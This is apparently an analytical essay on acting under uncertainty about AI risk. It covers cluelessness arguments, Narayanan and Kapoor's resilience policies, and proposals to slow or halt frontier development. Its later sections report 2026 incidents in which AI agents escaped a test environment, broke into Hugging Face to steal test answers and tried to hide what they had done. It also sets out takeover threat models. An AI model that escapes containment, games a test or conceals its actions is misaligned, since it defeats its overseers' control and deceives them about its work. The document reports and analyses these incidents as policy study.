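Suppose an effort's expected effect is again (2p − 1)m, where p is its chance of helping. If the evidence puts p anywhere from 45% to 60%, the expected effect ranges from −0.1m to +0.2m. Because it is positive for some members of the set and negative for others, the rule doesn't rank the effort against doing nothing, and the person may do either.

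This differs from a tie between the effort and doing nothing, which any improvement to the effort would break. Suppose a redesign adds a guaranteed benefit of 0.05m. The range moves to between −0.05m and +0.25m, which still includes zero, so the choice remains open. More evidence helps only if it moves the whole range to one side of zero. A study that narrowed p to between 48% and 55% would be a scientific advance but would leave the choice as open as before.

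Estimates are less likely to agree that an effort is worthwhile when the sizes of its possible help and harm are also uncertain. If the harm could be up to twice as large as the help, the effort has positive expected value on every estimate only if p, the probability that it helps, exceeds two thirds. Few people claim a probability that high for any ambitious effort in AI policy.

Mogensen's main application is a choice between the malaria charity, which spends about $4.50 on each net, and Make-A-Wish, which spends an average of $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. Almost everyone who tries to do good efficiently prefers the nets. But Mogensen argues that, on any reasonable probability assignment, most of the expected difference between them lies in the very long run, where even a minute change in the chance of human extinction outweighs the lives saved. It seems plausible that Make-A-Wish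 has the higher expected value on at least one assignment in the set, so someone who follows the rule and cares only about the total good need not prefer the nets.

Mogensen doubts that efforts aimed directly at preventing extinction escape this problem, even though they target what matters most. He argues that there is no good evidence that such efforts, including those against risks from AI, achieve their ultimate aims, and that none is coming, so people rely on the kind of intuition that has done poorly wherever anyone could check it. He expects that the rule would not make these efforts obligatory.

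Mogensen claims only that the unanimity rule can't be ruled out. He admits that he can't prove that a rational person's set must be so wide, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct anyway.

The rule also allows a person to turn down a certain gain, a problem Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if some proposition is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet reverses these payoffs, so anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. Yet if the probability of the proposition lies between 10% and 80%, the first bet has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50 and the second between −$7.50 and $10. The rule therefore allows a person to refuse each bet in turn. Elga concluded that rational probabilities must be single numbers. Mogensen does not reject the rule, because its rivals also have faults. One of them judges each act by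 its lowest expected value in the set, which he considers far too pessimistic to be a requirement of reason.

Another weakness is that the view's supporters criticize false precision but use a rule that depends on exactly where the range of admissible probabilities ends. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), Magnus Vinding argues that admissible probabilities shade gradually into inadmissible ones, while a slight change in the boundary can move the rule from "no verdict" to a firm preference. The rule favors the effort over inaction if the lower limit is 50.1%, but gives no verdict if it is 49.9%. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* (2026) adds that the boundary may itself be indefinite, so that a range of 45% to 65% is no more correct than one of 42% to 66%.

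### Consequences nobody has thought of

The argument so far concerns reasons that people know about but can't weigh. DiGiovanni, who has done most to apply it to AI safety, extended it to reasons that nobody has found. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni 2025) starts from the fact that people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. Some of these futures have never occurred to anyone, and others are familiar only under a rough label. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers futures that differ enormously in value, and so does "humans stay in charge". Both labels are therefore too vague to have expected values that a person could compare.

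DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone affected, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. A rule of thumb isn't enough without a reason to think that it tracks those consequences.
2. If a person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, there are no such grounds in either direction, and a best guess doesn't supply them.
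3. For any pair of acts, human understanding of the total consequences is in fact that coarse.

It follows that impartial concern for the total good never justifies choosing one act over another, even when the acts are AI safety work. To judge that a piece of safety work is positive in expectation, someone must weigh its known benefits against the known ways it could backfire, and then allow for the unknown ones. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can do this without an arbitrary step.

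Suppose the known effects of a safety project add up to an expected benefit of 0.2m, and the effects nobody has thought of add somewhere between −u and +u. The total is positive across that whole range only if u is less than 0.2m. The known effects don't limit how large u can be, and a person who ignores the unknown effects is in practice assuming that u is zero.

In the old lady's case, unknown effects could be ignored because they were as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni argues that this defence doesn't work here because discoveries aren't independent. Someone who learns of a new way for safety research to do harm should change their expectations about what remains to be found, and can then no longer treat unknown good and bad effects as equally likely. He adds that people find hypotheses in a biased order, perhaps because some are more interesting to think about, and that past discoveries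 have reversed judgements about how to do good.

This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that the unknowns cancel exactly. It is weaker support for the claim that they are large, and the third premise requires either the unknowns or the vagueness of the known outcomes to be large enough to overturn every comparison. DiGiovanni doesn't count how often a new consideration has reversed a judgement about AI safety rather than slightly strengthening or weakening it. By his own account, nearly all the ways of backfiring that prominent people raised in late 2025 were already known, though that could mean that everyone is searching in the same places. To learn more, he has suggested testing forecasting methods in fields where important considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which methods still work as the rate rises.

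EA Forum's *CFP* (2026) invited essays criticizing the argument, with prizes funded by Macroscopic Ventures. *Results* reports that the contest drew 76 essays. The judges awarded the winner $2,500 but withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. The judges, DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, had all written on the subject, so their verdict is only modest evidence that the critics failed.

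*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* reports that Clifton stepped down in 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, for reasons similar to Karnofsky's doubts. The post cites no statement by Clifton, so it is weak evidence of his motives. His interest in the problem is better documented, because *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, DiGiovanni's series of posts, recommends as background an essay with Clifton as first author.

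### Karnofsky's odds

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at the frontier AI company Anthropic. His doubts became well known through *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Rob Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be about 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49 for the kind of impact that draws most people into AI. He expected the figure to get closer to "50+ε%", or barely above even, as people learn more about obscure considerations.

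The shorthand "51/49" therefore slightly overstates Karnofsky's odds. If he means 50.1%, the expected reduction in risk is 0.002m, a tenth of what it would be at 51%. He was also talking about the effect of a person's work on the whole future, over billions of years. Wiblin suggested that over the next 20 to 50 years the odds for work on alignment or security might be 60/40, with no effect at all as the most likely result, and Karnofsky agreed that a narrower scope makes such odds more reasonable. *Why Even Experts Don't Know* reports his view as a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse, which omits both how close to even he meant the odds to be and the time scale.

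Karnofsky argued that measures against AI takeover can make it easier for the wrong people to seize power, and that measures against such a seizure can make AI takeover easier. He also argued that almost any work on AI influences policy somehow, and most policy makes power more or less centralised, so such work has close to an even chance of doing harm. He added that even a good researcher may do net damage by annoying the wrong person.

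Karnofsky still finds slim odds appealing when they bear on what may be the most important event in human history, and he urged listeners who had never looked for a job in the field to do so. His position is consistent, because a single probability just above one half gives a positive expected value, which can be worth having when the stakes are high enough. DiGiovanni, by contrast, denies that anyone is justified in assigning odds at all.

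Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all work on AI risk would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better than that, since noise averages out over a larger sample. If 101 independent efforts of equal size are each 51% likely to help, the chance that they help on balance is about 58%. With 10,001 efforts, it is about 98%. On these assumptions, a funder who supports many projects can be much more confident of helping on balance than someone who works on just one.

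But that depends on knowing that the average effort is slightly more likely to help than not. If the probability for each effort lies somewhere between 45% and 60%, the chance that 101 of them help on balance lies between about 16% and 98%, which is a far wider range. The conclusion also depends on the efforts being independent. Safety researchers read the same papers and share many assumptions, and if one of those assumptions is wrong, a thousand projects can fail in the same direction.

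### The case for acting on a best guess

Most people who reject cluelessness think a best guess can still guide action. They argue that a person has to do something, and that whatever they do, they behave as if they had weighed the options. A comment on DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* cites Elga to argue that probabilities should be sharp, in which case the unanimity rule never applies. Others appeal to track records, arguing that intuitions about what does good are surely a little better than chance, and that this is enough to act on.

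DiGiovanni answers that having to choose gives a person no reason to think one option is better, and that an intuition is one more piece of evidence to weigh. Intuitions deserve trust where people understand the mechanism deeply and have succeeded repeatedly in similar cases, and he thinks neither condition holds for the long-run effects of superintelligent AI. The earlier evidence on expertise supports him, since nobody has had feedback on whether a safeguard averted a catastrophe. The intuitions may still have some value, but nobody has measured it.

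Someone could compromise with him by averaging over the set. If every value of p from 45% to 60% counts equally, the average is 52.5% and the expected effect is 0.05m. Two thirds of the range lies above 50%. Measured as odds, the same range runs from about 0.82 to 1.5, and 73% of it lies above even. The answer depends on the scale, as it did with the colour of the book, so the average is another best guess.

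People who give this reply must rely on an estimate that they can't show is better than someone else's. They also can't justify considering only what suits them. As DiGiovanni points out, a person who trusts best guesses about the whole future should include as many strange and remote effects as possible, which the usual case for safety work rarely does. The reply does give them a verdict, which may well be right.

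### Work with few plausible downsides

Some safety researchers think the argument is weaker than it seems, because much technical work has a clear benefit and no comparably clear harm. For example, a programmer can mistakenly reverse a sign in the code that trains a model, so that training rewards what it should punish. OpenAI once made this mistake with a version of its GPT-2 model. A researcher who works out how to catch the error could conceivably do harm, but nobody has a serious account of how. On this view, we are clueless about an effort's net effect only if there are strong reasons to expect harm as well as benefit, not just a vague sense that anything could happen.

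The reply is consistent with Greaves's own conditions, and for work like this it seems right about foreseeable effects. DiGiovanni's point about effects nobody has foreseen still applies. The larger problem is the reply's narrow scope. A check for reversed signs is unlikely to lower existential risk by much, and the efforts that might lower it a lot are laws, treaties, new training methods and decisions about who builds AI, which can all backfire in well-known ways. A person who funds only what looks harmless will not support most of the work in the field.

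A cautious donor could save money until the evidence improves, and a cautious campaigner could seek measures that keep a government's options open. Karnofsky especially doubts the second approach. Nobody knows who will be in power to use an option once a government has it, or what they will use it for, so it is uncertain whether creating the option does more good than harm. Saving money avoids that problem, but only if the money is still useful when the evidence arrives.

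### Whether the argument proves too much

Governments decide whether to go to war, and people decide whether to have children, without being able to weigh the distant consequences. Greaves notes that these choices meet all three of her conditions. Most people still make such choices, using what she calls "sensible judgment", and someone paralysed by every one of them would seem unwell. She leaves open whether excessive worry about charitable giving is a similar disorder or whether her three conditions fail to explain that worry.

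DiGiovanni distinguishes everyday decisions from efforts to benefit everyone who will ever live. He says a comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. Most everyday decisions don't depend on such choices, because people care mainly about effects they understand. A couple deciding whether to have a child is thinking of their own lives and the child's, while a charity that aims to benefit everyone who will ever live can't limit its concern in that way. The distinction is sound for private choices but less useful to a finance minister who wants to do what is best for all future citizens.

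The argument does not strictly lead to paralysis either. It removes one kind of reason but leaves others, such as honesty and compassion, so someone who cannot know the total consequences of their actions may still help a neighbour or refuse to lie. Its permissiveness may be harder to accept than paralysis. If total consequences give no reason to favour safety work, they also give no reason to oppose a company that removes every safeguard from its models to ship them a month earlier. Anyone who wants to condemn the company would need other grounds, perhaps that it gambles with people's lives without their consent. Many will take this as proof that one of the premises is false. They may be right, but they still need to say which one, and the answer affects what they should do next.

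### Setting aside what one is clueless about

*Bracketing Cluelessness*, a philosophical paper that uses Mogensen's comparison of the two charities, proposes "bracketing", which means setting aside the consequences about which one is clueless and deciding by the rest. The paper starts from the same difficulty, that consequentialists must consider consequences even in the far future but can't give most of them precise probabilities without being arbitrary. Once the effect on human extinction is set aside, providing nets is better than providing treats, because saving children's lives is a clear benefit.

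Bracketing gives a verdict where unanimity gives none, and it matches how most people already behave. But it is uncomfortable for work on existential risk, because the main reason for that work is its effect on the far future, which is what one is clueless about. DiGiovanni argues that after bracketing, a person should arguably favour causes with nearer benefits. Work on AI could still qualify, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people alive today, but only if the work's effect over that shorter period is clear. Wiblin claims with his 60/40 estimate that this effect is clear.

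The method also needs a rule for choosing which effects to set aside. Suppose the law that keeps frontier AI in a few companies would certainly lower the risk from loss of control by three basis points, and would certainly raise the risk from power concentration by between one and six. The net effect is then somewhere between a decrease in risk of two basis points and an increase of three, so a person is clueless about the law as a whole, even though they know the direction of each effect. The law looks good if they set aside power concentration and bad if they set aside loss of control.

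## The view that policy should not rest on estimates of the risk

Legislators have to vote on laws even though nobody can trace all the effects. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, propose that governments deal with this by choosing measures that would be worth having whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is large or negligible, instead of basing policy on how likely one is.

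In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on these forecasts. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A donor who acts on Neyman's estimate of the value of a seat in Congress spends only the donor's own money, but a government that bans a model restricts people who may think the risk estimate behind the ban is absurd. They hold that the government owes those people a justification, because liberal democracy requires that the state not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

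### Three ways to support a number

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, a tested theory or their own record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for existential risk from AI.

Estimating a risk from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar earlier events. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented, but could also count as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction through AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply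 that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. With data from nuclear tests, they can also calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasts assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the theory used for asteroids, and it has no bearing on loss of control.

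That leaves the forecaster's judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. Track records may not show whom to trust, because someone who predicts elections well may be bad at predicting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is very hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Suppose F always gives an event's true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. They forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under two standard ways of grading forecasts, the logarithmic and Brier scoring rules, each would need to make about a hundred million and a trillion forecasts respectively for F to have a 95% chance of the better score. The numbers are so large because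 G's habit affects only one forecast in a hundred and worsens G's score only slightly when it does.

These figures overstate the difficulty. If F and G forecast the same events, luck affects both scores in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough. Asking only about rare events makes the check easier still. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because that would happen only 5% of the time if they were accurate. But it would take about 30,000 events to detect the error if someone says one in 10,000 when the true chance is one in a million. Even someone with a good record on other rare events might not forecast AI risk well.

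In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Their search, from September 2024, left out the blogs and books that they acknowledge dominate the debate. The review supports the complaint that the evidence is poor, but it can't show that the risk is small.

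The quality of the estimates matters because a government might act on them. When billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, so a guess of 1% would be enough to justify it too. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the guesses are too high, because AI research attracts people who believe that AI can change the world, and forecasting may attract people who already think a catastrophe is likely. They don't discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

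### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI's effects to be as profound as electricity's but gradual, because people and organisations take time to change. They ask policymakers to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Most of these measures build resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage.

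They use the term "no regret" policies for measures expected to help whatever happens with AI. Examples are research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and early-warning systems. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) adds AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report software flaws. It also recommends better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to protect against biological attacks. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so these defences would also work against someone who never used AI.

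They oppose most "nonproliferation" policies, which keep powerful AI in few hands, including licences to build models and bans on open-weight models that anyone can download and run. They also reject a halt to development. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that publicly available systems trail the best ones by a few months at most. A society that relies on one barrier is vulnerable if that barrier fails, for example because someone leaks a model. If everyone uses the same few models, one flaw also exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

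They don't reject every measure aimed at AI companies. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They call American export controls on chips modest, but doubt that the controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They demand stronger justification for a measure the more it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

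### Three rules and three policies

A policymaker who wants a robust choice can apply several rules, which can lead to different choices. Suppose a government must choose between strict licensing, active support for open-weight models, and spending on resilience, and doesn't know which of three worlds it is in. In the first, AI escapes human control unless only a few companies have it. In the second, the main danger is misuse, and in the third there is little danger of either kind. The scores below are invented, and compare each policy with doing nothing. The expected values assume probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for the three worlds.

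| Policy | AI escapes control | People misuse AI | Little danger | Expected value | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | +10 | −2 | −1 | −0.2 | −2 | 6 |
| Open models | −8 | +3 | +4 | +2.5 | −8 | 18 |
| Resilience | +1 | +4 | +1 | +1.9 | +1 | 9 |

A policy's regret is how much lower it scores than the best policy for what actually happens. If AI escapes control, resilience scores 1 and the best policy, licensing, scores 10, so resilience has a regret of 9.

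Open models have the highest expected value. A government that looks only at each policy's worst result chooses resilience, and one that wants to minimise its greatest possible regret chooses licensing. The choice by expected value also depends on the disputed probability that AI escapes control. If the other two worlds keep their relative odds, open models have the highest expected value when that probability is below about 16%, resilience does from there to about 27%, and licensing does above that.

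Narayanan and Kapoor test whether a policy does harm in any of the worlds, and only resilience passes. This is an advantage because a policy that beats inaction in every world has a positive expected value whatever probabilities people assign to those worlds, so people who disagree about the risk can all support it. Such a policy also satisfies the unanimity rule that Mogensen examined.

But the test compares a policy only with doing nothing, so a "no regret" policy can still do much worse than the best alternative, which is what decision theorists mean by regret. The test also doesn't show when to stop adding policies. If the effects add up, licensing and resilience together score +11, +2 and 0, so the package passes too. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that the effects add up, because they think nonproliferation draws attention away from better defences.

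### The judgements that remain

The figures in the table depend on assumptions about what each policy would do in each world. Someone who doubts that a government can enforce licences might cut their benefit in the first world from 10 to 6, and the least-regret choice would then be resilience. People who choose by least regret can avoid arguing about the probability of catastrophe, but they still have to argue about the effects of each policy.

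Even calling a policy "no regret" depends on such a judgement. METR's chart of AI progress is a kind of early warning, and it may have raised the risk by attracting investment. If it did, a similar early-warning system could do harm in the world where AI escapes control, even though such systems sound harmless.

Support for open models fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test more plainly. They concede that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but they still recommend it, cautiously and with readiness to change course. That advice makes sense only if they think such an AI is unlikely, and that judgment is itself a rough estimate of the risk. Changing course would also be difficult, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Their principle about freedom offers a partial defence, because supporting open models doesn't restrict anyone.

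In the essay on probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether a good policy shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the burden of proof is about who has to persuade the legislature, and is not evidence that restrictions are dangerous. For that claim they rely on the argument about single points of failure, which at least gives a mechanism that others can examine.

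### Options that someone else will use

Another response to uncertainty is to make sure that governments can act later. *Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting but that delay has its own risks. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, bases the case for keeping options open on several assumptions, including that AI could bring a change as great as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what such AI will do or how best to govern it, and that some government oversight is inevitable.

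Apart from the burden of keeping it, an option that a person keeps for their own use can hardly hurt them, because they can decline to use it. Governments are different, as Karnofsky objected, because someone other than the people who create the option will use it. Suppose a law lets a minister stop any training run. If the power is worth 10 when a minister uses it well and −15 when a minister abuses it, the law is worth passing only if good use is more than 60% likely. In the interview excerpts that DiGiovanni collected in *Quotes*, Karnofsky also recalls that people have been keen to give governments more power at some times and less at others.

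The objection is weaker against some of Narayanan and Kapoor's measures. Technical expertise and incident reports give officials knowledge without giving them new powers to abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor several regulators over one, which limits the damage a bad regulator can do. But Karnofsky's point applies to dispersing power too. If AI threatens to escape control, a government that has spread authority widely may find it harder to respond.

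### The cost of waiting

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, which also applies here. Narayanan and Kapoor propose adopting widely useful measures now and counting the evidence a policy would produce among its benefits. This works well for incident reporting, which is informative and imposes little burden. It helps less with a burdensome measure that works only if a government adopts it before the evidence is clear.

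The dispute is sharpest over what they call speculative risks, where further research could show that the true risk is zero. In early 2025, for example, the asteroid YR4 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They also count catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's goals conflict disastrously with people's, as a speculative risk. They think nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty.

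The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and co-authors, rejects the distinction. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well, and the middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 between 16% and 40%. The paper also argues that giving speculative risks a low priority is dangerous. In early March 2020, some people dismissed the prospect of a Covid pandemic as too dependent on unproven assumptions. If infections double every three days, waiting ten days for better data means about ten times as many infections.

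The Covid example is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't show which measures to take. Masks and tests would have been worth buying under almost any forecast, while closing schools required a fairly definite forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have never recommended that governments do nothing, could accept buying masks and tests and still ask for a strong justification for closing schools.

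Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt that he mostly talked past them. They also conceded that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. That is a reason to take some precautions against the world they consider unlikely, where resilience alone might achieve little.

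### How their view changed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got around their developers' restrictions, and some attacked outside systems. Many of these incidents happened while the companies were testing the agents. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They also didn't think it would be particularly hard to control AI systems without first giving them the right goals.

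Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admitted that they had paid too little attention to development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They now say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies are run to become an important way of pacing development.

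These mistakes were in forecasts of how companies would behave and how fast a technology would improve, and had little to do with the probability of extinction. A government can't choose a policy without making such forecasts.

Kapoor and Narayanan believe the incidents also support their prediction that dangerous behaviour would be discovered before it could do serious harm. The agents were clumsy at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. The prediction has been correct so far, although a series of small incidents doesn't guarantee that the next one will be small.

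Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless the trend breaks, for instance because AI automates AI research (recursive self-improvement). In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. STABL will measure progress towards such a break to provide early warning, and will also work on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence.

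An early warning is of little use unless someone has already decided how to respond. A legislature could specify in advance which test result would trigger which restriction, so that the decision would depend on an observation instead of a disputed probability. It would still have to judge whether the restriction would work in time. If publicly available models are only a few months behind the best ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a warning from testing the best model would give a government only those few months to act before public models caught up.

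## The view that the risk calls for a slowdown or a halt

Some people think no response could work once someone has built superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, so they see little use in an early warning. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and want governments to agree now that nobody may build superintelligence. Other people who fear the same outcome would accept slower progress, which the heads of several frontier AI companies supported in 2026.

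### The argument for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model does well on its training tasks, and the model's goals are a by-product that nobody can yet read or set precisely. They argue that if such a system became far more capable than people, even slightly wrong goals would give it reason to take resources that people need to live, and people could neither stop it nor try again.

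Anyone who accepts these arguments can support a halt instead of choosing between research projects. A donor to technical research has to guess which line of work will succeed, but a halt would help even if every line failed, because no one would build superintelligence.

The argument has at least five premises, and only part of it follows from the belief that the risk is significant:

1. Companies will probably build superintelligence fairly soon unless someone stops them.
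2. Nobody will know how to make it safe by then.
3. An unsafe superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and nobody could correct it afterwards.
4. Governments can agree on a halt and enforce it for long enough to matter.
5. The halt would do less harm than it prevents.

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks the risk is significant but probably rejects one of the first three premises. The last two are mainly about what governments can do, so they don't follow from any belief about the size of the risk. Supporters of a halt therefore still have to make predictions, but about whether states will keep an agreement rather than which research will work. That may be easier to predict, since there are many past arms treaties to learn from, but their record is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons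 programme.

MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits any training run to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. Members would track AI chips, monitor all but the smallest chip clusters, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using AI applications that are already safe. The drafters thought the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but they warned that better training methods could weaken it and acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

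Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a ban. The group's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years, partly by outlawing AI systems that rapidly improve other AI systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot", an incident that frightens people without doing irreparable damage. But warning shots are usually what creates political will. A campaigner who succeeds without one would gain years to set up inspections, and those years could matter a great deal.

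### How likely a halt must be to hold

Suppose that a halt that holds would halve the risk, because researchers would have more time. Suppose also that a halt that fails, perhaps because a secret project gets there first, would destroy a tenth of humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe. If r is the risk when companies carry on as they are, success lowers it by r/2 and failure raises it by (1 − r)/10. With q as the probability that the halt holds, attempting it lowers the expected risk if

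q × r/2 > (1 − q) × (1 − r)/10.

| Risk if companies carry on | Risk if the halt holds | Risk if the halt fails | Chance of holding needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 11.8% | 91% |
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 44% |
| 95% | 47.5% | 95.5% | 1% |

These figures are invented, but they help explain why MIRI campaigns for a treaty that most people consider unlikely. A failed halt can hardly make matters worse for someone who already expects a catastrophe. Even if failure made catastrophe certain, someone who puts the risk at 95% would need only about a 10% chance of success to justify attempting a halt.

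At lower levels of risk, the answer depends on how a failed halt would increase the risk. If failure raised it by two fifths of its previous level, people who put the risk at 2% and people who put it at 20% would both need a halt to have a 44% chance of success. Neither version includes the benefits of AI that a halt would delay.

### Proposals to slow down

The companies' proposals in 2026 were less drastic. Anthropic made the first in June, in *When AI builds itself*. By then, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, and Anthropic thought AI might eventually design its own successors without human help. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

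Anthropic held that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped, and they would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic could have paused alone immediately, but thought this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company was in front.

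In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. A week later, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By early August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026).

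The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. They asked for the option to slow down, so Karnofsky's objection to creating options applies to their request.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for progress to slow immediately. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked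 computers. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same continuous access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report four levels of international agreement that he described, from the easiest to the hardest:

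1. Ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. Limit the overall rate of AI development substantially, or even pause it.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. Governments could accept the first level without accepting the fourth, which makes the plan more practical than a treaty that must include everything. But the easiest agreements would do the least to reduce the dangers that prompted the essay. A ban on making biological weapons with AI would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Only the last two levels would slow AI development.

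### What had happened by December 2026

The other companies responded quickly. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit outside evaluators too. He added that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models and rents data centre capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right".

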